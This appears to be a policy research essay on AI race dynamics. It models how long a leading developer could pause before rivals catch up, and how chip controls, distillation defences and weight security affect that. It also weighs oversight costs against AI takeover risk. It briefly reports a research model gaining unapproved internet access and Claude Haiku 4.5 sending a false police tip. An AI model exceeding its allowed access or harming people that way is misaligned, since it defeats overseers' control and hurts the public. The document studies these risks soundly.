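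Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three, six, 12 or 24 months. The lead faded in about 20 percent of runs, whatever the length of the head start, but longer head starts tended to produce larger leads. With quick investment, the leader's income reached 100 times its rival's within 20 years in 46 percent of runs after a three-month head start and 62 percent after a 24-month one.

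These percentages are not probabilities for the real world, because they depend heavily on the range chosen for $\lambda_x$. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the draws were positive. Among the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a positive $\lambda_x$.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. If automated research quadruples that rate, it adds $3 \times 1.4 = 4.2$ a year. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after imitation and leaks. This gives $4.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.53$, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.50.

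That calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research. The simulation keeps the same $\lambda_x$ for 20 years, although a rival that replicated AGI could automate its own research too. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could end up very large but finite instead of growing forever. The result therefore depends on a lasting private feedback loop, which the model assumes but doesn't establish.

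It also works on a longer timescale than most forecasts of takeoff. Where $\lambda_x$ was positive, the leader took an average of about ten years to reach a 100-fold income gap. A rival might replicate AGI within months, before most of this economic growth could happen.

If the loop lasted, a rival would have to act early. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower restricted the leader's hardware and slowed the leader's research after the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. The strongest version of this policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one.

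Parker Whitfill, an economics researcher, objects to the idea that automated research favours the leader. Suppose a leader's sixth model helps build its seventh, and the seventh helps build the eighth. If the leader then releases the eighth, a follower can use it to build a ninth without having paid to develop the earlier ones. The feedback loop would then help whichever company made the best use of the latest model.

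This shows that a follower could catch up with few resources, but not that it would overtake the leader. The leader also has the eighth model, and has had it for longer. The follower needs enough chips to run the model as a researcher and to train its successor, and the leader can limit how much work outsiders do with the model.

Whitfill's objection is much weaker if the leader keeps its best models internal. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research and the leader completes one every six months. If the leader releases each model immediately, a follower with the same chips can do research equally fast. If it holds each model back for six months, the follower always has the previous model and works at half the leader's speed. If the follower stole the newest model, it could work as fast as the leader again.

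Secrecy has a drawback for the leader too. Sytsma's other two sources of a growing lead, learning from widespread use and buying hardware with higher income, both require the leader to deploy its AI in the economy. A leader that keeps its best model in the laboratory protects its research feedback but gives up much of what the other two sources would add. It can recover some of the income by selling weaker models, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, but rivals can learn from those models.

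### Evidence that research is accelerating

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

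Epoch AI had found no speed-up as of August 2026, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate. METR's estimate is for October and covers one company, using its internal data, so METR could have seen an acceleration before it was visible elsewhere. METR also measured well-specified tasks, and progress on them could accelerate without an equal change in the judgement and long-term planning that AGI would need.

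Whether faster progress at one company lengthens its lead depends on its rivals' progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and a rival's has not, in six months Anthropic would make what used to be a year's progress, and the gap would grow by six months' work at the old pace. If the rival instead followed the same path after a fixed delay, the gap in capability would still grow, but the lag in months would not. Determining which case applies would require a similar assessment of Anthropic's rivals.

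On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the update may not be independent of METR's finding.

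The group also forecasts how long takeoff will last, over the same range as Gan's scale. Gan reports that the group's published median forecasts run from nine to 18 months. Each forecast also gives a 10 percent chance of a much longer takeoff, from more than 3.6 years in one forecast to more than 15.5 years in another. The comparison below assumes constant speed and a follower six months behind.

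| Length of takeoff | Six-month lag as a share of it |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 67 percent |
| 18 months | 33 percent |
| 3.6 years | 14 percent |
| 15.5 years | 3 percent |

Even forecasters who use the same model can therefore differ on whether a given lag would last for most of the takeoff or hardly any of it. This uncertainty is much larger than the uncertainty in today's measured lags, which mostly run from two to ten months.

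Older forecasts gave more weight to long takeoffs. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, part of the same work as Davidson's 2023 report, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of AI research to being able to automate all of it. It gave about a 10 percent chance of less than a year, 30 percent of less than three years and 70 percent of less than ten. The AI Futures Project uses different starting and finishing points, so only part of the change in forecasts reflects new evidence.

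### How quick replication affects takeoff

How quickly other companies replicate AGI can also affect the speed of takeoff. If several companies get AGI within weeks of each other, more of the world's researchers and chips will be working with it. Each company may also find improvements that the others missed.

Splitting the world's AI chips among several companies could slow each one down. Under Gan's assumption that four times the compute gives only twice the pace, a company with a quarter of the chips would do research half as fast as a single company with all of them. If four such companies shared nothing and made the same discoveries, the frontier would advance at half the speed. If they shared everything immediately and never duplicated work, their combined pace could be up to twice as fast as the single company's.

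Real competitors would probably be somewhere in between, because they keep some methods secret and learn others from papers, products and former staff. Rivalry could also bring in more investment. If it led investors to pay for four times as many chips, each of the four companies could work as fast as the single company would have.

Commercial competition can take chips from research too. At full speed, the leader in Gan's model uses half its compute to make its AI more capable and 45 percent to serve customers. If a rival released an equally capable AI, the leader might have to offer customers more service at lower prices, which would leave fewer chips for research. Or it might cut service to customers to stay ahead. A company with no close rival would have less reason to do either and could more easily go slowly.

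For this reason, faster replication does not always make a lead less valuable. Suppose faster replication cuts the lag from six months to four, but the extra competition shortens takeoff from 18 months to 12. The lag is still a third of the takeoff, and everyone outside the leading companies has six fewer months to respond.

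## How long a leader could stand still, and what lengthens that time

A leader that stops improving its AI stays ahead until its nearest rival catches up. In the opening example, Birch needed ten months to reach Aster's level while Aster kept improving. If Aster had stopped, Birch would have needed about 18 months, because it would gradually have run out of things to learn.

### Deriving the catch-up time

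Gan's formula for how long a leader could stand still uses three quantities. $G_0$ is the capability gap on the day the leader stops. $a$ is how much capability the follower gains each month from its own research. $\delta$ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version, $a$ and $\delta$ stay constant.

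The first step is to find the gap after the halt. Each month it shrinks by $a$, plus a fraction $\delta$ of whatever is left:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a+\delta G), \qquad G(t)=\left(G_0+\frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t}-\frac{a}{\delta}$$

The second step is to find when the gap reaches zero. Setting $G(t)=0$ gives the catch-up time:

$$T^*=\frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u=\frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

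Here $u$ is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, both measured on the day of the halt.

The third step compares this with the lag. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader was moving at $a+\delta G_0$, so it was $G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$ months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by that lag gives

$$\frac{T^*}{\text{lag}}=\frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

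The ratio depends only on $u$. Birch was gaining 1.5 points a month from learning and 0.5 from its own research, so its $u$ was 3 and the ratio was 1.85. Ten months times 1.85 is 18.5 months, which matches the example.

Gan also uses the formula in reverse, to infer how much China learns from the United States. The AI Futures Project estimates a lag of about six months (the middle of its range) and a catch-up time of about a year, which give a ratio of 2 and a $u$ of about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for $u/(1+u)$, or about 80 percent, of China's progress.

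The table follows this case month by month, with the initial gap set at 100 units.

| Months after the halt | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six to close the rest. By the end, it is progressing at a fifth of its original speed.

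The leader gains extra time only because the follower depends on it. A follower that learns nothing from the leader doesn't slow down. As $u$ approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, so a follower that is six months behind catches up in six months.

### A leader that slows down instead of stopping

Suppose the leader keeps improving at a reduced speed $\nu$. The gap then moves towards the level at which the leader's progress exactly balances the follower's:

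$$G^*=\frac{\nu-a}{\delta}$$

If $\nu$ is at least as large as $a$, this level is zero or higher and the follower never overtakes the leader. If $\nu$ is smaller than $a$, the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader finishes its takeoff first. The leader therefore only has to match the follower's own research to avoid being overtaken, because diffusion stops once the follower catches up.

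In the 12-month case, the follower's own research runs at about 20 percent of the leader's full speed, so a leader that slowed to a quarter of its full speed would stay ahead indefinitely. One that slowed to a tenth would lose the lead after a little over 16 months.

A leader moving at half speed stays in front, but the gap falls from 100 units towards 37, which leaves it less time to stop later. If it then halted completely, the follower would catch up in less than seven months, compared with 12 at the start.

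In Gan's full model, research accelerates and the leader needs less compute to stay ahead. The follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full pace. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader can match the follower with 1.7 percent of its usual research compute. That is 0.86 percent of all its compute, down from the 50 percent it uses for research at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5 percent of its compute for research, it falls behind after about 20 months. If it uses 5 percent, it keeps the lead, but the time the follower would need to catch up drops to as little as four and a half months.

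Losing the lead for a while might not matter if the aim is to finish first. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader stands still for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader's compute keeps growing during the pause, and once the leader restarts, it reaches the top of the scale in 3.6 months, before the follower does. The follower has had nobody to learn from since it took the lead. A 12-month limit therefore matters most if a rival could do serious harm, or gain a lasting advantage, during a temporary lead.

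### How far to trust the 12 months

The main weakness of this calculation is that Gan fits the model to two judgements, the AI Futures Project's lag and catch-up time. If both are right, the model implies the 80 percent share, but no one has measured that share.

Small changes in the inputs also have large effects. If China would need 12 months to catch up, the share is 94 percent with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. The leader would have to maintain 6 percent of its full speed in the first case and 42 percent in the second, so a leader that slowed to a quarter of its full speed would keep its lead only in the first case.

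The evidence on distillation doesn't settle which figure is closer, partly because diffusion also includes papers, former staff and stolen secrets.

The model's diffusion term also relies on the assumption that a follower learns less each month as the gap shrinks. A developer that halted might keep its best AI model on sale, however, and a follower could go on collecting answers from it at full speed. Learning would then slow down later than in the table, and the follower would catch up sooner.

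The result also depends heavily on the follower's compute. Gan keeps the lag at six months but gives the follower more of its own research capacity and less diffusion.

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Follower's research capacity relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81 percent | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61 percent | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41 percent | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
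| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 months |

With equal compute, the catch-up time is shorter than the lag because the follower has 1.41 times the research capacity the leader had six months earlier.

The last row fits another leading American company better than it fits China. With equal compute and the two-week lags of early 2026, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of about two weeks, so a company that halted alone would have very little time. Even if the 12-month estimate is right, it applies only to a halt by all the leading American developers, which would probably require a government rule or an agreement between them.

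### What the model implies about lengthening a lead

Policy can lengthen the catch-up time by slowing the follower's own research or by reducing what it learns. Gan models chip controls as slower research and better security for research secrets as reduced diffusion.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
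| Own research is 25 percent slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion is half as fast | 14.9 months |

Halving the growth rate of the follower's research capacity adds little to the time a leader could stand still, because the effect builds up slowly. After a year, the follower has 1.4 times its original capacity instead of 2 times. The slower growth also affects only the follower's own research, which starts out as the smaller source of its progress.

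These are drastic changes for a gain of one to three months, but the table assumes each one begins on the day the leader halts. Measures that start earlier also widen the gap before the halt. Suppose, in the constant-speed example, diffusion halves while the leader is still moving at full speed. The follower can no longer keep pace and falls further behind. After about ten months, the lag has grown from six months to nine, and the follower would need almost 21 months to catch up with a halted leader. The lag eventually levels off at 12 months, and the catch-up time at 24.

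Other estimates are much larger, perhaps because they describe how far behind China would be after measures to extend the lead had taken effect, whereas Gan's describe how long a leader could stand still if the measures had only just begun. IFP, an American policy think tank, puts the lead over China at about eight months. It estimates that tighter chip controls would add several months and that stopping distillation would add about seven, though the seven-month figure comes from the American AI industry, which wants action against distillation. In the best case, IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years.

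Gan also treats the two kinds of measure as separate, but chip controls can reduce diffusion too, since distillation takes compute. IFP adds that a small student model gains less from a large teacher than a bigger student would. Gan's model therefore probably understates what chip controls can do. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of any of these measures.

### Chip controls

American production of AI computing power is 50 to 100 times China's, according to IFP, but American developers have only about ten times as much available to use as Chinese developers. IFP attributes the difference to four gaps in export controls. The United States has approved sales of some powerful chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200. Smugglers bring in others. The US government doesn't enforce rules that would stop foreign factories from making chips for Chinese front companies. And Chinese developers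 have been able to rent chips in other countries.

Chips can be smuggled on a very large scale. Anthropic notes that American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. But renting chips abroad was simpler, and it appeared to be legal until late 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese firms. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 this way, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

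A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to end this. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give a company headquartered in China access to more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers need an American licence to provide chips for this purpose, and data centres need one to start using their existing chips for it. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

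The first reports of the rule's effects come from anonymous sources. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations says the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not come out until mid-2027. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

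Longer waits between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as the last. The wait adds an average of three months to the lag when releases come every six months, and six months when they come once a year. Doubling Moonshot's interval would therefore add about three months to its average lag, though another Chinese developer might release something better in the meantime.

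The companies are already looking for ways around the rule. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. If that is true, a better design has made up for some of the missing computing power.

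Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do two quadrillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic used to run models, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Huawei could compensate by making more chips, but in the forecast Anthropic cites, Huawei's total output is only a few percent of Nvidia's.

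The effects will differ between companies. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Triolo expects it to become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

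### Defences against distillation

Distillation defences could work faster than chip controls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences affect the later stages of training, which developers use to update existing models. Limits on computing power mainly affect the large initial training runs for new flagship models.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported that distillers were obtaining 90 to 99 percent less of Claude's reasoning because of new safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and said its system wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate uses. These figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own models, but The Business Times' sources agree that such defences have slowed Z.AI and Moonshot.

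How much a 90 percent fall in stolen reasoning would slow diffusion depends on how much of what Chinese developers learn from American ones comes through distillation. If distillation supplied half, blocking it completely would halve diffusion, as in Gan's 14.9-month case, but if it supplied a quarter, diffusion would fall by only a quarter.

Developers are also unlikely to stop distillation completely, because followers can change their methods or their source. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there have bought access from resellers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. They can also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, in which the model's developer would see nothing unusual. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says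 that buying these records makes distillation hard to stop entirely.

Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. Its access to American capabilities therefore depends on the least protected model still worth copying. One company's defences lengthen the country's lead only if the other leading companies have similar ones. IFP wants the government to assure companies that sharing information about distillers won't break competition law, and to help set minimum safeguards for the whole industry.

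### The nine-month estimate

Tom's Hardware estimated in late November 2026 that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months in September. It based this on the new chip rule and tighter defences against distillation, but gave no calculation. The best available measurement had not yet changed much by 3 December, when Raschka still put the leading open model, which is Chinese, three months behind.

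A nine-month lag is a plausible forecast. The constant-speed example reaches it about ten months after diffusion halves, and doubling Moonshot's release interval would have a similar effect. Both would take until well into 2027, so a lag that stayed at three or four months through next year would be evidence against the claim that Chinese developers depend mainly on American models. If diffusion did account for 80 percent of their progress and all of it stopped, they would fall behind by another 0.8 months every month.

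### Security for weights and research secrets

Theft of the weights could undo all of these measures. In Gan's formula, theft reduces the gap to zero, which makes the catch-up time zero too. IFP says that well-resourced state attackers can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't currently stop them. It expects foreign governments to make such theft a priority if an American company develops AI that can fully automate AI research.

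During a halt, the leader's best model stays the same, so an attacker has more time to reach it, but the leader can also use that time to improve its security. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing down and working urgently on security than by racing ahead with today's defences.

IFP recommends that the government write guidelines for Security Levels 4 and 5, the top two on a five-level scale, and build a trial data centre to one of those standards. RAND estimates that a secure facility for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept, or $277 million to $345 million at a scale for a large organisation. That is under 1 percent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. Such a facility could protect copies of a model used for sensitive government work, but a developer that sells its model to the public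 would have to protect the weights in every data centre that runs it.

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights because they are also in people's heads. Secrecy can also conflict with oversight. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, so that they couldn't use computing power set aside for safety to improve their models' capabilities. It is more hesitant about making American companies publish all their AI research, which China could then use, unless Chinese companies would steal the secrets anyway.

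### Whether the United States could slow down alone

If most Chinese progress comes from American models, slowing American frontier development would slow China too. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, argues on this basis that the United States might be able to slow AI worldwide without a treaty. Even if Chinese developers are racing to keep up, they might not be able to take the lead if American progress slowed. Under Gan's overtaking condition, too, a follower with weak research of its own can stay close behind an advancing leader for years and still be unable to overtake if the leader slows.

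The AI Futures Project adds that China might choose to slow down as well, since it also wants AI development to be safe. If China didn't slow down, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. The group thinks a unilateral slowdown could gain at most about a year.

*America First* calls its argument speculation and asks for an estimate of what proportion of each foreign model's abilities comes from public American models. It also suggests that American companies could slow their public releases while continuing to make progress internally. Slower releases would preserve their lead and give the rest of the world more time to prepare. But they wouldn't slow the development of the most capable systems, which are the ones safety researchers would need more time to study.

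A plan to slow down alone also depends on controls that may lose their effect. Chan expects the new restrictions to widen the gap at first but later leave China less exposed to foreign controls, because its developers will have learned to train on Chinese chips. China has threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to hold back its industry.

Anthropic replies that China was investing heavily in its own chips long before the export controls and still can't make enough of them. Like Epoch AI, it doubts that ingenuity can replace chips for long. Both points are reasonable, but they are stronger for the next year or two than for the time it would take to build a new chip industry.

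By pushing China toward self-reliance, controls could increase the measured lead of the United States while reducing the time it could safely stand still. If the leader halted, a follower nine months behind that keeps pace through its own research would catch up in about nine months, while a follower six months behind that gets 80 percent of its progress from the leader would need 12.

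## What a short lead leaves oversight able to do

The leading American developers might be able to halt together for 12 months before China caught up, but one that halted alone might have only two weeks. Any testing, repair or outside review that stops the leader's progress has to fit into that time, which suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Oversight costs the leader time.
2. The leader can spend only its catch-up time before a rival without such oversight draws level.
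3. The rival's system will be as dangerous as the leader's would have been.
4. The leader's oversight does nothing to protect people from the rival's system.

If all four are true, the length of the lead caps the value of oversight.

Suppose Aster's AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released unchecked, and a year of tests and repairs cuts this to 10 percent. Birch checks nothing, so its AGI also carries a 40 percent risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is $1-0.6\times0.6=64$ percent without Aster's checks and $1-0.9\times0.6=46$ percent with them. Aster's checks can't bring the total below the 40 percent risk from Birch's AGI.

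That 40 percent floor would remain even if Aster were five years ahead, because Birch would eventually build its AGI. A longer lead would lower the floor only if Aster used the extra time to make Birch's system less dangerous or to protect people from it. The argument therefore depends most on the claim that one developer's oversight can't protect against another developer's system.

### What oversight costs the leader

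Estimates of how much of a lead oversight would use up range from days to years, largely because they concern different kinds of oversight. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, looks at the most discussed American safety bills, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly require large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

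Alexander allows $25 million for the tests, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that GPT-6 seemed likely to cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 percent of training costs as the total for everything. Outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1 percent.

On Alexander's figures, the United States has ten times as much compute as China, and a 2 percent rise in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times. This is not the same as losing 2 percent of the lead in months. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. If equal ratios of compute are worth equal amounts of time, the share of the lead lost is

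$$\frac{\log_{10}(10/9.8)}{\log_{10}(10)}\approx 0.9\text{ percent},$$

or three to six days. By the same conversion, selling China enough good chips to cut the advantage from ten times to two would cost 70 percent of the lead, or eight to 17 months.

Alexander also considers the case where his estimate is badly wrong and ten such rules each add 10 percent to the cost of training. That would double the cost, and the United States would lose 30 percent of its lead. The larger weakness of the estimate is that it mainly counts the financial cost of oversight. A test that delays the next training run by a month shortens the lead by a month, even if the test is cheap.

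In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the much harder task of making an advanced AI safe enough to rely on. He compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one that doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to have more than a 25 percent chance of producing an aligned AI. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take longer by at least 50 percent or two years, whichever is less.

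If the careless project takes one year, the careful one takes at least 18 months, and if the careless one takes six years, the careful one takes at least eight. This minimum delay never exceeds two years, but the actual delay could be longer.

Suppose a careful leader faces a careless rival that started $L$ months later, and the careless route takes $T$ months. The rival finishes $T+L$ months after the leader starts. The leader needs at least $1.5T$ months (for $T$ up to four years), so it can finish first only if $T$ is less than $2L$. With a four-month lead, the careless route would have to take less than eight months, and with an eight-month lead, less than 16. If takeoff took 18 months by the careless route, the leader would need at least nine extra months and would lose even with an eight-month lead.

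A leader can slow down somewhat without being overtaken if its rival depends on it for progress. A leader that takes 27 months instead of 18 still moves at two thirds of its full speed on average. In Gan's model, China's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed, so China couldn't overtake it. With the same delay, the leader would lose its lead over another American company with equal compute.

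Yudkowsky's evidence comes from other kinds of engineering. NASA has produced almost error-free software for some projects, but at about 100 times the usual cost per line. A space probe needs unusually thorough checks because nobody can repair it after launch. Engineers don't know in advance which part will fail, so they can't limit the extra work to that part. In an AI project, people would have to approve the system's major actions, so it could go no faster than they could review them.

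These comparisons make a long delay plausible, but they don't measure how long it would be. They also predate AI that can do research. If AI can do much of the safety work, the careful project might need less extra time, though people would still have to understand the results before relying on them.

Alexander and Yudkowsky could both be right, because checking a system for a dangerous ability may take the leader a few days, while repairing a system that has one may take longer than the whole lead.

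Skipping oversight may also gain less time than it appears to. Lawfare argues that a leader that speeds up often helps its rivals catch up, because they learn from its discoveries. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.

Abiri concludes that it makes no sense to give up permanent safeguards for an advantage that lasts only months. This argument is convincing if takeoff is slow. In a fast takeoff, a few months might be enough for the leader to secure a permanent advantage, and the trade could look worthwhile to a developer that cared mainly about winning. Abiri adds that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, but much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation.

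### How long checks take in practice

Developers' pauses have so far lasted days, while outside reviews and new laws have taken months or years. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Those 11 days are most of a two-week lead over an American competitor, but a small part of a lead of four to eight months over China.

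On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had unusual access, yet it still couldn't settle the question about three months after the date of the claim, and it would have had more trouble with a more capable model.

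It can also take months to notice that something has gone wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that detecting and reporting this had taken two months, a delay the police called unacceptable. On Gan's 18-month path, the leader covers 40 percent of the scale in the last two months. A similar delay at that stage could leave the developer investigating one system while using a far more capable one.

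Congress works on a longer timescale. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but Transformer reported in December 2026 that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI also took four years to go from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

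| What happened | Time | Compared with a four-month lead | Compared with an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days | 9 percent | 5 percent |
| Detecting and reporting the false tip | 2 months | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| METR's review, counted from July | About 3 months | 75 percent | 38 percent |
| Wait before most of the SAFE AI Act starts | 18 months | 4.5 times as long | 2.25 times as long |
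| Defining a "critical" incident | More than 4 years | Over 12 times as long | Over 6 times as long |

Only the 11 days came directly out of a developer's working time. Anthropic could keep developing models while METR reviewed its claim, and a law doesn't slow the leader before it takes effect. Slow oversight often fails because it arrives too late, without shortening the lead. Governments can avoid that by passing laws and training inspectors before anyone has AGI, but they can't test a system until it exists.

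A deadline for reviewers protects a developer's lead by limiting how long a review can delay release. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The developer would know the maximum delay in advance, but the requirement would achieve little unless CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish on time.

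### Whether the leader has to stay in front

The time rivals need to catch up constrains the leader only if it insists on staying ahead. Redwood Research has written a plan for a hypothetical developer called Magma. The outcomes that would end the plan include a coordinated pause of more than about four months by frontier developers, and Magma willingly letting a rival overtake it.

A developer that accepted second place could put all its computing power and staff into safety research, then give the results to whoever was in front. Giving up the lead would also be strong evidence that its warnings were sincere. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and a co-author take the idea seriously but think company executives are unlikely to agree to it. The new leader might also be unable or unwilling to use the results. That objection is reasonable, though a company that wants to keep its lead has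 a motive to raise it.

The argument for protecting the leading developer's lead is much weaker if a competitor is more careful. If that competitor overtakes it, the most capable system will belong to a developer more likely to handle it safely.

### Whether the rival's system is as dangerous

A rival's system could be safer than the leader's for reasons unrelated to the leader's oversight. Its developer might take more care, or its government might impose its own rules. Astral Codex Ten points out that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to the United States. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would also have far fewer copies of its system to supervise, and those copies could do less damage before anyone noticed.

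There are also reasons to expect a rival's model to be more dangerous than the leader's. A company trying to catch up has to divide scarce computing power between safety and closing the gap. A thief who takes the leader's model gets whatever safe behaviour the leader trained into it, but not the staff who know its faults. The thief can also retrain the model, which could remove that behaviour. It is reasonable to start by assuming equal danger when nothing is known about the rival, but that assumption is hard to defend as a general rule.

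### Whether one developer's work protects against another's system

Safety methods can reach rivals through papers, former staff and released products, as other research does. Whether rivals use them depends on how much money and time they take. A method that adds 1 percent to the cost of training may spread quickly, especially if it also makes the product more reliable, but a company that is racing won't want one that doubles the time needed. The leader can therefore protect more people by making safety methods faster and less expensive to use than by making its own system slightly safer.

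The leader can also build defences. If its AI is the first that can find a certain kind of security flaw, the leader can help software companies fix such flaws before a rival's AI can exploit them, and those fixes will last after the lead ends. The leader could also use its AI to design better ways to check what other developers are doing, or to demonstrate a danger convincingly enough that governments act.

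Defences work best against dangers that people can identify in advance. They may not stop a superintelligence that finds an attack nobody expected. Yudkowsky responds to proposals of this kind by arguing that a careful developer's aligned AI isn't enough if a careless developer can build an unaligned one a few months later. The careful developer would have to use its AI for what he calls a "pivotal act", a step that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned system.

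That conclusion follows if a single unaligned superintelligence could defeat everything that existed before it. But ordinary defences might be enough if many aligned systems with much more computing power could contain it. The leader's head start also matters, because Aster's AGI would already have been at work for months when Birch's appeared.

### What a pause achieves in Gan's simulations

The AI Futures Project gives an example in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation by the United States alone could cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the country ahead of China. This would still allow a risk of about 1 percent per company each month, which the group calls enormously high.

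Gan builds a model around these figures, which are judgements. The results are illustrations of how a pause might work, not forecasts. In the model, the chance of catastrophe at each moment is

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

$F$ is the AI's capability and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. $h(F)$ is the danger of having a system of that capability, which accumulates every month. $k(F)$ is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose behaviour nobody knows yet. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. At the usual level of effort, a year of safety research cuts both dangers to about 36% of what they would otherwise be. If the leader moves at full speed, three quarters of its risk comes in the last three months, when it crosses the second half of the capability scale.

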